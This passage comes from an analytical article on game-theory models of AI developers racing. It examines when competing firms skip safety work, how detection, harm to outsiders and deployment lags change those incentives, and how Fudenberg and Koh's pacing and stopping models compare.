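| Total, whenever it arrives | 0% | 67% |
| Discounted at 5% a year, 3-year race | 5% | 68% |
| Discounted at 5% a year, 10-year race | 15% | 72% |
| Discounted at 5% a year, 30-year race | 39% | 80% |

The upper boundary stays between 67 and 80 per cent across methods, so the prediction that competition favours skipping safety doesn't depend much on which one is used. The lower boundary ranges from 0 to 39 per cent, so conclusions about whether developers gain when they all skip safety are much less reliable.

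At a 5 per cent discount rate, a race would have to last about 24 years before the lower boundary reached the 33 per cent given by the per-step formula. A race that long can still count as short in the model if the prize is large enough compared with the income. In a three-year race, the discount rate would have to be about 41 per cent a year for the boundary to reach the same level. For the battery firms, skipping tests saves ten months, which puts the lower boundary at about 4 per cent. A setback risk of 20 per cent, at which both firms had seemed better off skipping the tests, therefore lies well inside the dilemma zone.

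### Which way of counting fits

Total winnings are a reasonable measure when the prize comes once and its value hardly depends on the date. Discounting suits a single project when the money could be used elsewhere. It requires a discount rate, and the choice of rate matters a great deal over decades.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, trace discounting to three broad sources, which are impatience, the risk that the reward will no longer be available, and changes in the standard people use to value it, such as inflation. They conclude that waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. A growing prize therefore weakens the case for hurrying in a race. If the battery market grew by 3 per cent a year, the lower boundary for a 30-year race would fall from 39 to 18 per cent. If it grew by 5 per cent, there would be no collective reason to hurry.

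Uncertainty about the discount rate has a similar effect. Tannira and Bettencourt show that when the danger of losing a reward is itself uncertain, the average discount rate falls as the delay lengthens. In the simplest version of their formula, with an initial rate of 5 per cent, a reward *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + 0.05*t*) of its full value. The lower boundary for a 30-year race is then 20 per cent, about half its value under a constant rate. For a three-year race, it falls only from 5 to 4 per cent.

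The per-step average suits a firm that runs one race after another, but only if the firm survives its setbacks. In an endless series of three-year races, with future payoffs discounted at 5 per cent, two firms that can always start again do better by skipping safety if the setback risk is below 35 per cent, which is close to the per-step figure. If a setback puts a firm out of business, the firm also loses all its future prizes, and the threshold drops to 5 per cent, the same as for a single race.

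## Long races: when the income along the way outweighs the prize

In the million-step race for a prize of 10,000, leaving the prize out of the formulas moves the thresholds by less than half a percentage point.

### Where the joint gain comes from

Without the prize, safety is collectively preferred when

p_r > 1 − π₁₁/π₂₂ = 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

The speed advantage *s* drops out when both developers skip safety. They split each step's market evenly, just as two safe developers do, and the finish is too far away for an earlier arrival to matter. Their only gain is the money they would have spent on safety.

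Without detection, the threshold is 2*c*/*b*, the share of a careful developer's income spent on safety. In the standard example, safety costs 1 out of an income of 2, so the threshold is 50 per cent. If safety cost 0.2, it would be 10 per cent. Han and colleagues describe unsafe behaviour in long races as "speedy innovation", but in this limit the developers' joint gain comes from cheaper rather than faster development.

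Detection lowers the threshold because two unsafe developers lose income whenever both are caught in the same step. At a detection probability of 50 per cent, the threshold is 33 per cent. If the detection probability is above 71 per cent, two developers do better by playing safe even with no setback risk.

The speed advantage disappears only because the model averages earnings over steps. If developers cared about total earnings instead, and the income stopped at the finish, two unsafe developers would sell for only 667,000 steps instead of a million. With a detection probability of 10 per cent, the threshold would then fall from 49 to 24 per cent. The per-step figure is better if firms keep selling after the race.

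### The reversed dilemma

The earlier comparison of races of different length left out conditionally safe developers, who start safe and then copy their rival. Against an always-unsafe rival they lose the prize, but that hardly matters in a long race. From the second step onward, they earn the same as any unsafe developer facing an unsafe rival. With a detection probability of 10 per cent, that is 1.98 per step, compared with 0.84 for a developer that stays safe.

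Han and colleagues find that in a long race, conditionally safe developers spread at the expense of always-unsafe ones when

p_r > ½ × (1 − π₁₁/π₂₂).

This is exactly half the collective threshold. The table uses the full formulas, including the prize, with a detection probability of 10 per cent.

| Steps (W) | Safety collectively preferred above | Conditionally safe selected above | Behaviour between the two thresholds |
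|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 77% | Less safe than developers would jointly prefer |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% | Slightly safer than they would prefer |
| 100,000 | 49% | 28% | Safer than they would prefer |
| 1,000,000 | 49% | 25% | Safer than they would prefer |

The order of the thresholds changes at about 9,300 steps. In shorter races, the dilemma is that developers skip safety when they would all be better off playing safe, but in longer ones they play safe when they would all earn more by skipping it. In the million-step race, for example, everyone earns 1 per step by playing safe. If everyone skipped safety, they would average 1.19 per step at a setback risk of 40 per cent and 1.47 at a risk of 26 per cent.

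Han and colleagues conclude that some long races call for encouraging risk-taking instead of compliance with safety rules. One way to do this in their model is to monitor less. With a setback risk of 20 per cent and a detection probability of 50 per cent, imitation favours safe play, which earns 1 per step. With a detection probability of 10 per cent, imitation favours skipping safety, and developers average 1.58. The switch happens at a detection probability of about 39 per cent. When the setback risk is high, however, Han and colleagues find that a moderate level of monitoring gives the highest average earnings.

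This surprising recommendation depends on some questionable features of the model. The size of the reversed dilemma also depends on the number of developers and the reach of a setback.

### Crowded markets and shared setbacks

With more developers, the reversed dilemma covers a wider range of risk. For a market of 6 per step and a detection probability of 10 per cent, the collective threshold rises from 26 per cent with two developers to 81 per cent with five (see the section on payoffs). The threshold for conditionally safe play is the collective threshold divided by the number of developers, so it rises only from 13 to 16 per cent. Five developers would therefore be more careful than is good for them as a group at any setback risk from 16 to 81 per cent.

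Most of this widening occurs because more developers share a market of fixed size. If the market grew in proportion to the number of developers, at 3 per step for each, the collective threshold would stay at 26 per cent. The reversed dilemma with five developers would then run from 5 to 26 per cent, which is wider than with two developers but much narrower than in the fixed market.

Shared setbacks have the opposite effect. In the extension, a careful developer also loses earnings when its unsafe rival has a setback. This does not change the collective threshold, which depends only on comparing groups whose members all behave alike. In the million-step race with a 10 per cent detection probability, the threshold for conditionally safe play rises from 25 to 33 per cent if the careful developer loses half its earnings. If it loses everything, the threshold rises to 49 per cent, the same as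 the collective one, and conditionally safe play no longer produces a reversed dilemma.

Han and colleagues consider this an improvement, since developers skip safety in more of the cases where doing so raises their average earnings. But, as in short races, the extension assumes that two always-unsafe developers do not endanger each other. If either one's setback ruined both, and the setbacks were independent, the collective threshold would fall to 29 per cent, and the threshold for conditionally safe play would also be 29 per cent. Developers would then have no reason to want more risk-taking than imitation already produces, and they would be better off playing safe at many risk levels where the original assumption makes skipping safety more profitable.

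### Does the loser escape the risk?

The low threshold for conditionally safe play depends on who can suffer a setback. This check and the two that follow are not in Han and colleagues' paper.

In the paper's payoff formulas, a conditionally safe developer that meets an always-unsafe rival bears no setback risk, even though it skips safety in every step but the first. Only the rival's earnings are multiplied by 1 − *p_r*. This seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the risk as proportional to how often a developer skips safety. By that description, a developer that skipped safety in 999,999 of a million steps would bear almost the full risk.

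Later papers on the same kind of race offer a possible explanation. Cimpeanu and colleagues, and Han and colleagues in their paper on positive and negative incentives, link the risk to the precautions that the *winning* team skipped. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the instructions told participants that only winners, including those who tied for first, could suffer a setback. Pham and colleagues also state that a company that finishes behind keeps its earnings from the rounds, however unsafe it was. Since a conditionally safe developer ends half a step behind an always-unsafe one, it faces none of this risk.

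That rule makes sense if the danger comes from the finished technology, which only the winner deploys. It makes much less sense in a long race, where developers earn nearly all their income from products they sell along the way. For example, a battery firm in second place can still have a factory fire or be sued by its customers.

If conditionally safe developers bear the risk whenever they skip safety, they earn (1 − *p_r*)π₂₂ against an always-unsafe rival, the same as another always-unsafe developer would. In a long race, the condition for them to spread becomes

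π₁₁ + (1 − p_r)π₂₂ > 2(1 − p_r)π₂₂,

which simplifies to π₁₁ > (1 − *p_r*)π₂₂. That is the condition for safety to be collectively preferred. The two thresholds coincide, and the part of the reversed dilemma that comes from conditional play disappears. The same happens with any number of developers.

Whether losers bear the setback risk makes a large difference in a population of 100 developers using all three rules. In the million-step race, with a setback risk of 40 per cent, a detection probability of 10 per cent and the same strength of imitation as before (β = 0.1), the population follows the always-unsafe rule about an eighth of the time if losers escape the risk and about 70 per cent of the time if they bear it. Developers would also jointly prefer that rule at this level of risk.

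### How detection makes developers too careful

Even if losers bear the risk, a reversed dilemma can still arise from developers that are always safe. They resist always-unsafe ones in a long race when

p_r > 1 − (π₁₁ + π₁₂)/(π₂₁ + π₂₂).

Unlike the collective threshold, this threshold depends on the speed advantage, because a fast developer takes a larger share of each step's market from a slow one. Without detection, it is 53 per cent for a speed advantage of 1.1, 64 per cent for 1.5 and 80 per cent for 3. All three exceed the collective threshold of 50 per cent, so without detection, always-safe developers face the ordinary dilemma, in which competition produces too little safety.

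Detection reverses the order. The table gives the long-race thresholds for a speed advantage of 1.5. The last column assumes that losers are exempt from the setback risk.

| Detection probability | Safety collectively preferred above | Always safe selected above | Conditionally safe selected above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% | 56% | 25% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

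The threshold for always-safe play is lower than the collective threshold when π₁₂/π₂₁ exceeds π₁₁/π₂₂. With these payoffs, that requires a detection probability above 17.5 per cent.

When a developer is caught cutting corners, its sales go to its rival, unless both are caught in the same step. A moderate chance of detection therefore strongly affects which behaviour spreads but only weakly affects what developers would jointly prefer.

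Han and colleagues call detection a simple form of regulation. For always-safe developers, the advice to encourage risk-taking therefore means loosening a rule that is already strict. It gives no reason to think that developers in a long race would be too careful if nobody were checking.

Cimpeanu and colleagues include only always-safe and always-unsafe developers, and many of their long-race simulations use a detection probability of 60 per cent. At that level, imitation favours always-safe play whatever the setback risk, although the developers would jointly prefer to skip safety when that risk is below 22 per cent. Unsafe play was more common on networks where a few developers have very many connections, which mostly raised earnings but was occasionally excessive. But making only the best-connected developer out of about a thousand permanently safe turned the whole population safe in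 most runs, even at a setback risk of 10 per cent, where everyone would have earned 15 per cent more by skipping safety.

The model also assumes a very light penalty for being caught. In a million-step race with a detection probability of 10 per cent, an always-unsafe developer would be caught about 67,000 times and lose only one step's income each time. If being caught costs a developer its income for a substantial part of a long race, Han and colleagues find the same result as if detection were certain. By their formula, at a detection probability of 10 per cent, even a 17-step penalty would make two developers prefer playing safe at any setback risk. The long-race case for encouraging risk-taking therefore depends on regulators punishing offenders lightly despite catching them often.

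### Harm to outsiders

The thresholds so far leave out harm to people outside the race. In the paper on incentives, Han and colleagues defend the focus on private risk by arguing that the danger from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively.

For many kinds of harm, that seems doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness appears in sexual images made without their consent. Companies then have too little reason to invest in preventing the harm, especially when it is delayed or hard to trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that deploy AI agents without checking their work properly. These companies spend less on checking when they expect to bear less of the cost of failure, and if they expect to bear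 almost none of it, they will check as little as they can.

Such harm is easy to add to the model. Let *h* be the harm that one developer's setback does to outsiders, divided by the number of steps the developer works. When everyone skips safety, each developer then contributes (1 − *p_r*)π₂₂ − *p_r* × *h* per step to society, compared with π₁₁ when everyone is safe. Society is better off with safety when

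p_r > (π₂₂ − π₁₁)/(π₂₂ + h).

If outsiders lose as much as the developer does, *h* equals π₂₂ and the threshold halves. In the million-step race with a 10 per cent detection probability, it falls from 49 to 25 per cent. It falls to 12 per cent if outsiders lose three times as much as the developer, and to 5 per cent if they lose nine times as much.

If outsiders lose as much as the developer, the collective threshold halves, to the level at which imitation starts to favour conditionally safe play. Developers' caution is then no longer excessive, even if losers escape the setback risk. If outsiders lose more, the ordinary dilemma returns. For example, if they lose three times as much as the developer, developers skip safety at risks between 12 and 25 per cent, although society would be better off if they didn't.

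A high detection probability can still make developers too careful. At 50 per cent, imitation favours always-safe play at any setback risk. But if outsiders lose as much as the developer, society would be better off if everyone skipped safety when the risk is below 17 per cent.

Outsiders may also gain from faster development, which would raise the threshold. If customers valued the extra speed at 1 per step for each developer and lost that benefit in a setback, the threshold would be 66 per cent instead of 49, assuming no harm to outsiders. The recommendation to encourage risk-taking could therefore still hold where customers gain a lot from speed and accidents hurt mainly the firm responsible, but it is much weaker for a technology whose failures can hurt many people who never bought it.

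Making developers liable for harm may not solve the problem, because the model assumes that a setback takes everything a developer has earned in the race, leaving only its other assets to pay victims. In law, someone who cannot fully compensate victims is *judgment-proof*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes that even large firms can be in this position and explains why they would not choose to insure themselves against claims they could never pay in full. Compulsory insurance could help, because the firm would then pay for the risk through its premiums before any accident.

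### What could change the length of the race

Han and colleagues mention two limits of their model that matter when comparing short and long races. Unsafe conduct may lengthen the race, and reaching a distant goal may require winning several races.

If unsafe developers have to redo work after someone finds a fault, they may need more steps to finish. In a 100-step race with a speed advantage of 1.5, 50 extra steps would cancel the advantage, because safe and unsafe developers would finish at the same time. In a very long race the thresholds would hardly change, since they do not depend on the number of steps. The effect could matter a great deal in races of intermediate length. If careless developers damaged confidence in the whole technology and lengthened everyone's race from 6,000 to 12,000 steps, the dilemma would reverse.

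Han and colleagues add that the race may also depend on public trust in AI and on claims about how close the finish is. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* likewise lists the effects of users' trust and public scandals among the open questions for models of AI races.

The model keeps the risk of a setback fixed however many steps a developer takes, but that risk could also depend on the length of the race. If each unsafe step had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a setback, an always-unsafe developer would face a risk of less than 0.01 per cent in a 100-step race, but about 49 per cent in a million-step race. At roughly that higher level of risk, two developers in the long race would do better by playing safe. A long race could thus make safety more valuable to developers because there are more opportunities for something to go wrong.

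Han and colleagues treat artificial general intelligence as something a developer could reach in a single race, but they expect that it would require solving many smaller problems, each on its own timescale. A million steps of work might turn out to be 10,000 short races of 100 steps, each with a prize of 10,000. At a setback risk of 40 per cent, two developers would earn 19 per cent more by both skipping safety in the single long race, but 9 per cent less by doing so in each short race.

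## When safety knowledge advances at its own speed, and rivals see each other late

In the race models of Han and colleagues, risk depends only on how developers behave. A developer that skips a test runs the same risk whether it skips it this year or in ten years. But some dangers shrink with time. If chemists find out next year why a new kind of battery catches fire, a firm that launches in two years can avoid a risk that no amount of testing would remove today.

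This benefit of waiting is central to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), in which Fudenberg and Koh model pacing by two profit-seeking firms.

### The gap between capability and safety

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its *capability* is its total progress so far, so a firm at full speed adds one unit of capability per unit of time. The *frontier* is the leading firm's capability. Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety knowledge keeps up with firms that develop at half speed.

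The firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard that depends on the size of the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If they stop developing, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier. For example, if the frontier is 0.2 units above the threshold and the threshold rises at a rate of *g* = 0.5, the firms remain at risk for another 0.4 units of time.

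A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how much its rival's capability lowers it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of imitation in the earlier model.) With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 units of capability earns 22 per cent more, while its rival earns 10 per cent less. If both gain 0.1, both earn 11 per cent more. Fudenberg and Koh always assume that α exceeds β, so equal gains in capability raise both firms' profits until a disaster occurs.

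### What a slowdown costs

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If they *race*, both go at full speed, which moves the frontier above the threshold and starts the hazard. If they *pace*, both advance at speed *g* and face no danger.

A firm that paces gains 1 − *g* fewer units of capability per unit of time. If it paces alone, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. If both firms pace, each also loses less to its rival's progress, so its profits grow more slowly by only (1 − *g*)(α − β).

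These two costs are the cutoffs in the paper's main result. The lower one comes from comparing what the two paths are worth. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, and with profits measured relative to their current level, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) to each firm. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

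The upper cutoff applies to a leader on the threshold whose rival is some way behind and will race whatever happens. While the leader paces, its profits grow at *g*α − β and it faces no hazard. If it races, they grow at α − β and the hazard is λ. It gains by pacing for a while when

λ > (1 − g)α.

The table gives the results for α = 2 and β = 1. Equilibrium strategies must remain best replies even when one firm is ahead.

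| Hazard when g = 0.5 | Hazard when g = 0.9 | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Above 0.2 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

When the hazard is low, no agreement to pace forever can last. The worst a rival can do to a racing firm is race too, so a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race. If a joint race is worth more than pacing, the firm will leave any agreement to pace.

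So a partial safety improvement can make disaster more likely. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and engineers reduce the hazard above the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. The firms could have paced without risk at 0.6, but at 0.4 permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If they race instead, the probability of disaster is 33 per cent in the first unit of time and approaches certainty as the race goes on. The firms are slightly better off, because the extra profits outweigh the risk for them, but people outside the industry may not be.

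### When both outcomes are possible

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival, with *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it paces until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, those profits are worth 0.340. By the paper's formula, they would be worth 0.370 if the rival also paced after catching up.

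The leader therefore slows down if it expects the rival to slow down too, and races otherwise. Both firms would prefer that both slow down, but neither can bring this about on its own. A credible public commitment could be enough, even with no penalty for breaking it. Below the lower cutoff, a statement of intent alone would have no effect.

Above the upper cutoff, racing fails as a strategy only because a leader would depart from it. A leader can remove the danger by slowing down, since its own capability sets the frontier. If the firms are level, a firm that slows down alone falls behind while its rival keeps the danger going. The deployment-lag version of Fudenberg and Koh's model starts the firms level and requires only a Nash equilibrium from that position, so joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard.

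Firms could also make their behaviour depend on the past. In a *grim trigger*, both firms pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. This threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. In that case, the grim trigger sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as racing, so the lower cutoff is the same as before.

Cooperation between the firms can still be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh describe another equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. With α = 2, this equilibrium requires the discount rate and the hazard to sum to less than 2. The first turn takes the frontier above the threshold. A regulator that saw the two companies alternating might conclude that they had stopped racing, although they would still be exposing everyone to the risk of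 disaster.

### A hazard that grows with distance

The hazard will often rise as capability moves further ahead of safety knowledge. The *effective hazard* summarizes a rising hazard as a single number that can be compared with the cutoffs. It is the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value to the firms as the rising hazard does. It is also a weighted average of the hazards they would face during the race, with less weight on dates that they discount heavily or are unlikely to survive to.

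In the example with the leader, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance. After one unit of time at full speed, the frontier is 0.5 units above the threshold and the hazard is 3.2. The effective hazard is only 0.9, because firms with a discount rate *r* of 3 care mostly about the early part of the race. If *r* were 1.5, the effective hazard would be 1.26, above the upper cutoff. Patience favours pacing because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

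Faster safety research also favours pacing, but how much depends on the shape of the hazard. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, both cutoffs fall towards zero as *g* approaches 1, and racing eventually stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps the frontier closer to the threshold when rivals race. With α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, the paper's formulas imply that if the hazard rises by at most 4 per unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1. If it rises by less than 2 per unit, permanent pacing is never an equilibrium.

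Firms also will not always wait if they start well above the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.7, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, two tied firms prefer to pause only if safety knowledge can catch up within about 0.07 units of time. If the wait is longer, they race forever, because they lose growth during a pause and remain in danger until it ends. An agreement to pace is much easier to sustain if it begins before capability is far ahead of safety knowledge.

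This analysis takes *g* as given. If researchers need access to frontier systems to learn how to make them safe, a pause would also slow safety research and so achieve less than the model implies. A pause would achieve more than the model implies if companies used it to move their engineers to safety work.

### Progress that rivals see late

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a *deployment lag*, *L*. A firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after *L* units of time.

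A firm that has agreed to pace can now speed up in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, it has built a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *L* is the lag. If both then go at full speed, the rival can never catch up. With *g* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.2, the lead is 0.1 units, which makes the cheating firm's profits about 10 per cent higher than in a race between equals.

Secretly speeding up is worthwhile only if the lag is long enough. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit, while secretly speeding up is worth 0.387 with a lag of 0.1 and 0.411 with a lag of 0.3.

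For a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, the paper's condition gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

L* = (1/k) × ln[β(1 − g)(r − g(α − β)) / (((1 − g)α − λ)(r − α + β + λ))],

where k = r − α + βg + λ.

With *g* = 0.5, *k* is 2.2 and the expression in square brackets is 1.25/0.81, or 1.54. Its logarithm is 0.434, so *L** is 0.197. The table shows how the limit changes with the speed of safety research. The last column assumes that profits would double every year if both firms raced.

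| Speed of safety (g) | Longest lag at which pacing survives | The same lag in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Pacing fails at any lag | – |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 10 months |
| 0.65 or more | Pacing survives any lag | – |

Raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly triples the tolerable lag. With faster safety research, a firm gives up less by pacing and gains a smaller lead from a given period of secret racing. At speeds of 0.65 and above, a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

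The calendar column needs care because the model does not fix the length of a unit of time. One unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. With these values of α and β, two racing firms multiply their profits by about 2.7 in that time. If profits double every year, one unit of time is about 17 months.

But that also fixes the other rates. A discount rate of 3 per unit would make a dollar due in a year worth only 12.5 cents today, and a hazard of 0.7 would mean a 38 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. If the firms discounted at a more ordinary 10 per cent a year, one unit would last 30 years. The longest lag at *g* = 0.5, which is 0.20 units, would then be almost six years rather than three months. Racing profits would grow by only about 3 per cent a year, and the hazard would be about 2 per cent a year.

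Changing the discount rate alone also has a large effect. At *g* = 0.5, the longest lag rises from 0.20 to 0.74 if *r* falls from 3 to 1.1. Patient firms care more about the permanent race that would follow once the rival found out.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator of AI models such as METR. This would shorten the lag. According to the table, disclosure would matter most when *g* is between 0.3 and 0.65. Below that range, firms would race even if they could see each other's progress immediately, and above it pacing can continue without disclosure.

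This part of the analysis assumes that a hidden model creates no danger until the firm deploys it, which seems too favourable to secrecy. If internal use could cause a disaster, the cheating firm would face the hazard sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. But its rival would also be in danger without knowing it.

### Stopping for good

About two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed a simpler race in *Racing to Ruin*. Both firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. It keeps selling what it has built, but its profits fall if its rival continues.

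The danger comes only from developing the technology, as if disaster struck when the frontier crossed a threshold whose position nobody knows. Once both firms stop, the frontier no longer moves and the danger is over. Waiting has no value of its own, because nobody learns to make the next step safer in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They show that the frontier then cannot pass a certain ceiling, which is the point where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and would never advance again. Such a firm gains by continuing until the proportional increase in profits from another small step falls to the probability of disaster that the step adds.

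The firm in this thought experiment is too optimistic, because its real rival may keep advancing and take some of its gains. If this firm would still stop at the ceiling, so would any firm whose rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so it has no reason to go further. The argument also works for more than two firms.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development also continues at least to the point where a monopolist would stop. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own next step, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

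In one of their examples, each unit of technology raises the value of a firm's market at a rate of 0.3, and the firm's share of that market depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. When the two firms are level, the gain in share adds 0.5 to the return on a small step, for a total of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The ceiling is 3.47 units of time, when the hazard reaches 0.8. The floor is 1.91.

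Perfect information stops the firms from racing forever, but it does not make the race safe. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms go as far as 3.47, and the probability of a disaster before then is 78 per cent. If the firms always split the market evenly, whatever their technology, both limits would be 1.01 and the probability of disaster would be 22 per cent, so competition for market share accounts for most of the danger.

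### When a rival learns late that a firm has stopped

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay averaging 1/ω units of time, so a higher ω means faster detection. A firm learns little from hearing no news, because its rival may still be developing or may have stopped undetected. Until the news arrives, a firm that stops first still faces the danger and falls further behind.

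The main illustration starts at a point where each firm would already like to stop if the other did. A firm's own technology raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. The payoffs below are per unit of current profit and assume an average delay of one unit of time.

| Outcome | Payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.00 |
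| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 6.88 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 4.68 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |

A firm does far better by stopping first than by racing forever, but it does better still if its rival stops first. The race is therefore a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Both firms may race past the ceiling even though each would stop at once if it knew that the other had stopped.

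Delay makes overshooting possible but not inevitable. The firms may instead stop together at the start, and neither would then regret it.

Faster detection reduces the gain from holding out. If the average delay falls from 1 unit to 0.1, the advantage of stopping second shrinks from 2.19 to 0.63, while the loss from racing on together stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay. The bound can still be many times the delay. In this illustration, it applies only to average delays shorter than about 0.05 units, and at a delay of 0.01 it allows an expected overshoot of 0.18. With a hazard of 1, that could mean a 17 per cent chance of disaster.

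If detection is very slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a rival is unlikely to notice a stop in time to follow it. In the illustration, this happens when the average delay is 15 units or more. That threshold seems surprisingly high, since a racing industry has about a one in three million chance of surviving 15 units. It is this high because the delay is random. Even when the delay averages 15 units, the rival may learn of the stop almost immediately, and if both firms stop early, they benefit greatly.

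If every delay were the same length, the limit would be only about 2.3 units. So for inspections on a fixed schedule, the model with random news may greatly overstate how slow monitoring can be.

### Why faster detection can first hurt and then help

Everything above assumes that each firm knows its rival is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may keep going whatever happens. They call such a rival a "crazy type", although a firm that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way.

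Willing firms can coordinate in two ways. Both can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Faster detection makes stopping first easier, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreed date, because a firm loses little by racing past that date until it finds out whether its rival has stopped.

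The table uses the same profits and hazard as before, but each firm now thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the second and third columns, a willing rival stops at the agreed date. In the fourth, it stops only after learning that the other firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop at the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
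|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When firms see each other's actions after an average delay of 3.3 units, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop at the agreed date does best to stop then too. With a delay of 1 unit, it does better to wait until it sees that the rival has stopped. The rival has the same incentive, so neither stops. Stopping first is also worse than racing forever, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When the delay falls to 0.5 units, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, so one firm can stop first and the other can follow.

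In this example, the harmful range runs from an average delay of about 2.3 units down to about 0.56. Improving detection within that range doesn't help, and improving it from 3 units to 1 makes things worse. Even below that range the benefit is limited, since at a delay of 0.5 the paper guarantees only that the probability of two willing firms racing forever is at most 90 per cent. With immediate detection, that bound falls to 30 per cent.

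With these profits and this hazard, faster detection first hurts and then helps only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, at least one of the two ways of coordinating works at every speed of detection. If each firm really has an 8 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that both are is less than 1 per cent, so in nearly every case at least one firm would race to disaster anyway.

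The illustration also uses a discount rate of 0.1, although the paper's assumptions require a rate above 0.25 for these profits. At a rate of 0.5, the same reversal occurs when the chance of a willing rival is between about 22 and 36 per cent. The effect therefore does not depend on the low discount rate, and it may matter for firms that distrust each other less. It is a reason to combine better monitoring with steps that build confidence in a rival's intentions, rather than to avoid monitoring.

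### How the two models differ

| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin* |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's choice | Any speed up to 1, changeable at any time | Full speed until it stops for good |
| Source of danger | Capability above the safety threshold | Further development by the leading firm |
| Effect of a pause by both firms | Danger ends once safety catches up | Danger ends at once |
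| Value of waiting before the next step | The step becomes safer | None |
| What a rival learns late | That a firm has sped up | That a firm has stopped |
| Type of delay | Fixed | Random |

Fudenberg and Koh justify treating stopping as irreversible by arguing that a firm might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. That could be true of a company that leaves the industry, but one that pauses for a few weeks keeps its staff and computers, so the model with adjustable speeds fits it better. Rivals also have to keep monitoring a paused firm, because proof that it has paused may be out of date a week later, while proof of a permanent exit is needed only once.

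Whether the danger ends when development stops matters even more. In an appendix to *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at its highest level after development stops, so stopping only keeps the danger from growing. The ceiling moves to the point where the proportional gain from another step equals λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with technology. In the market-share example, the gain is 0.8 and this expression can never exceed 0.4, so there is no ceiling. The reassuring result about perfect monitoring can therefore disappear if an advanced system remains dangerous for as long as it exists. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem in the later paper because safety knowledge eventually catches up with existing systems.

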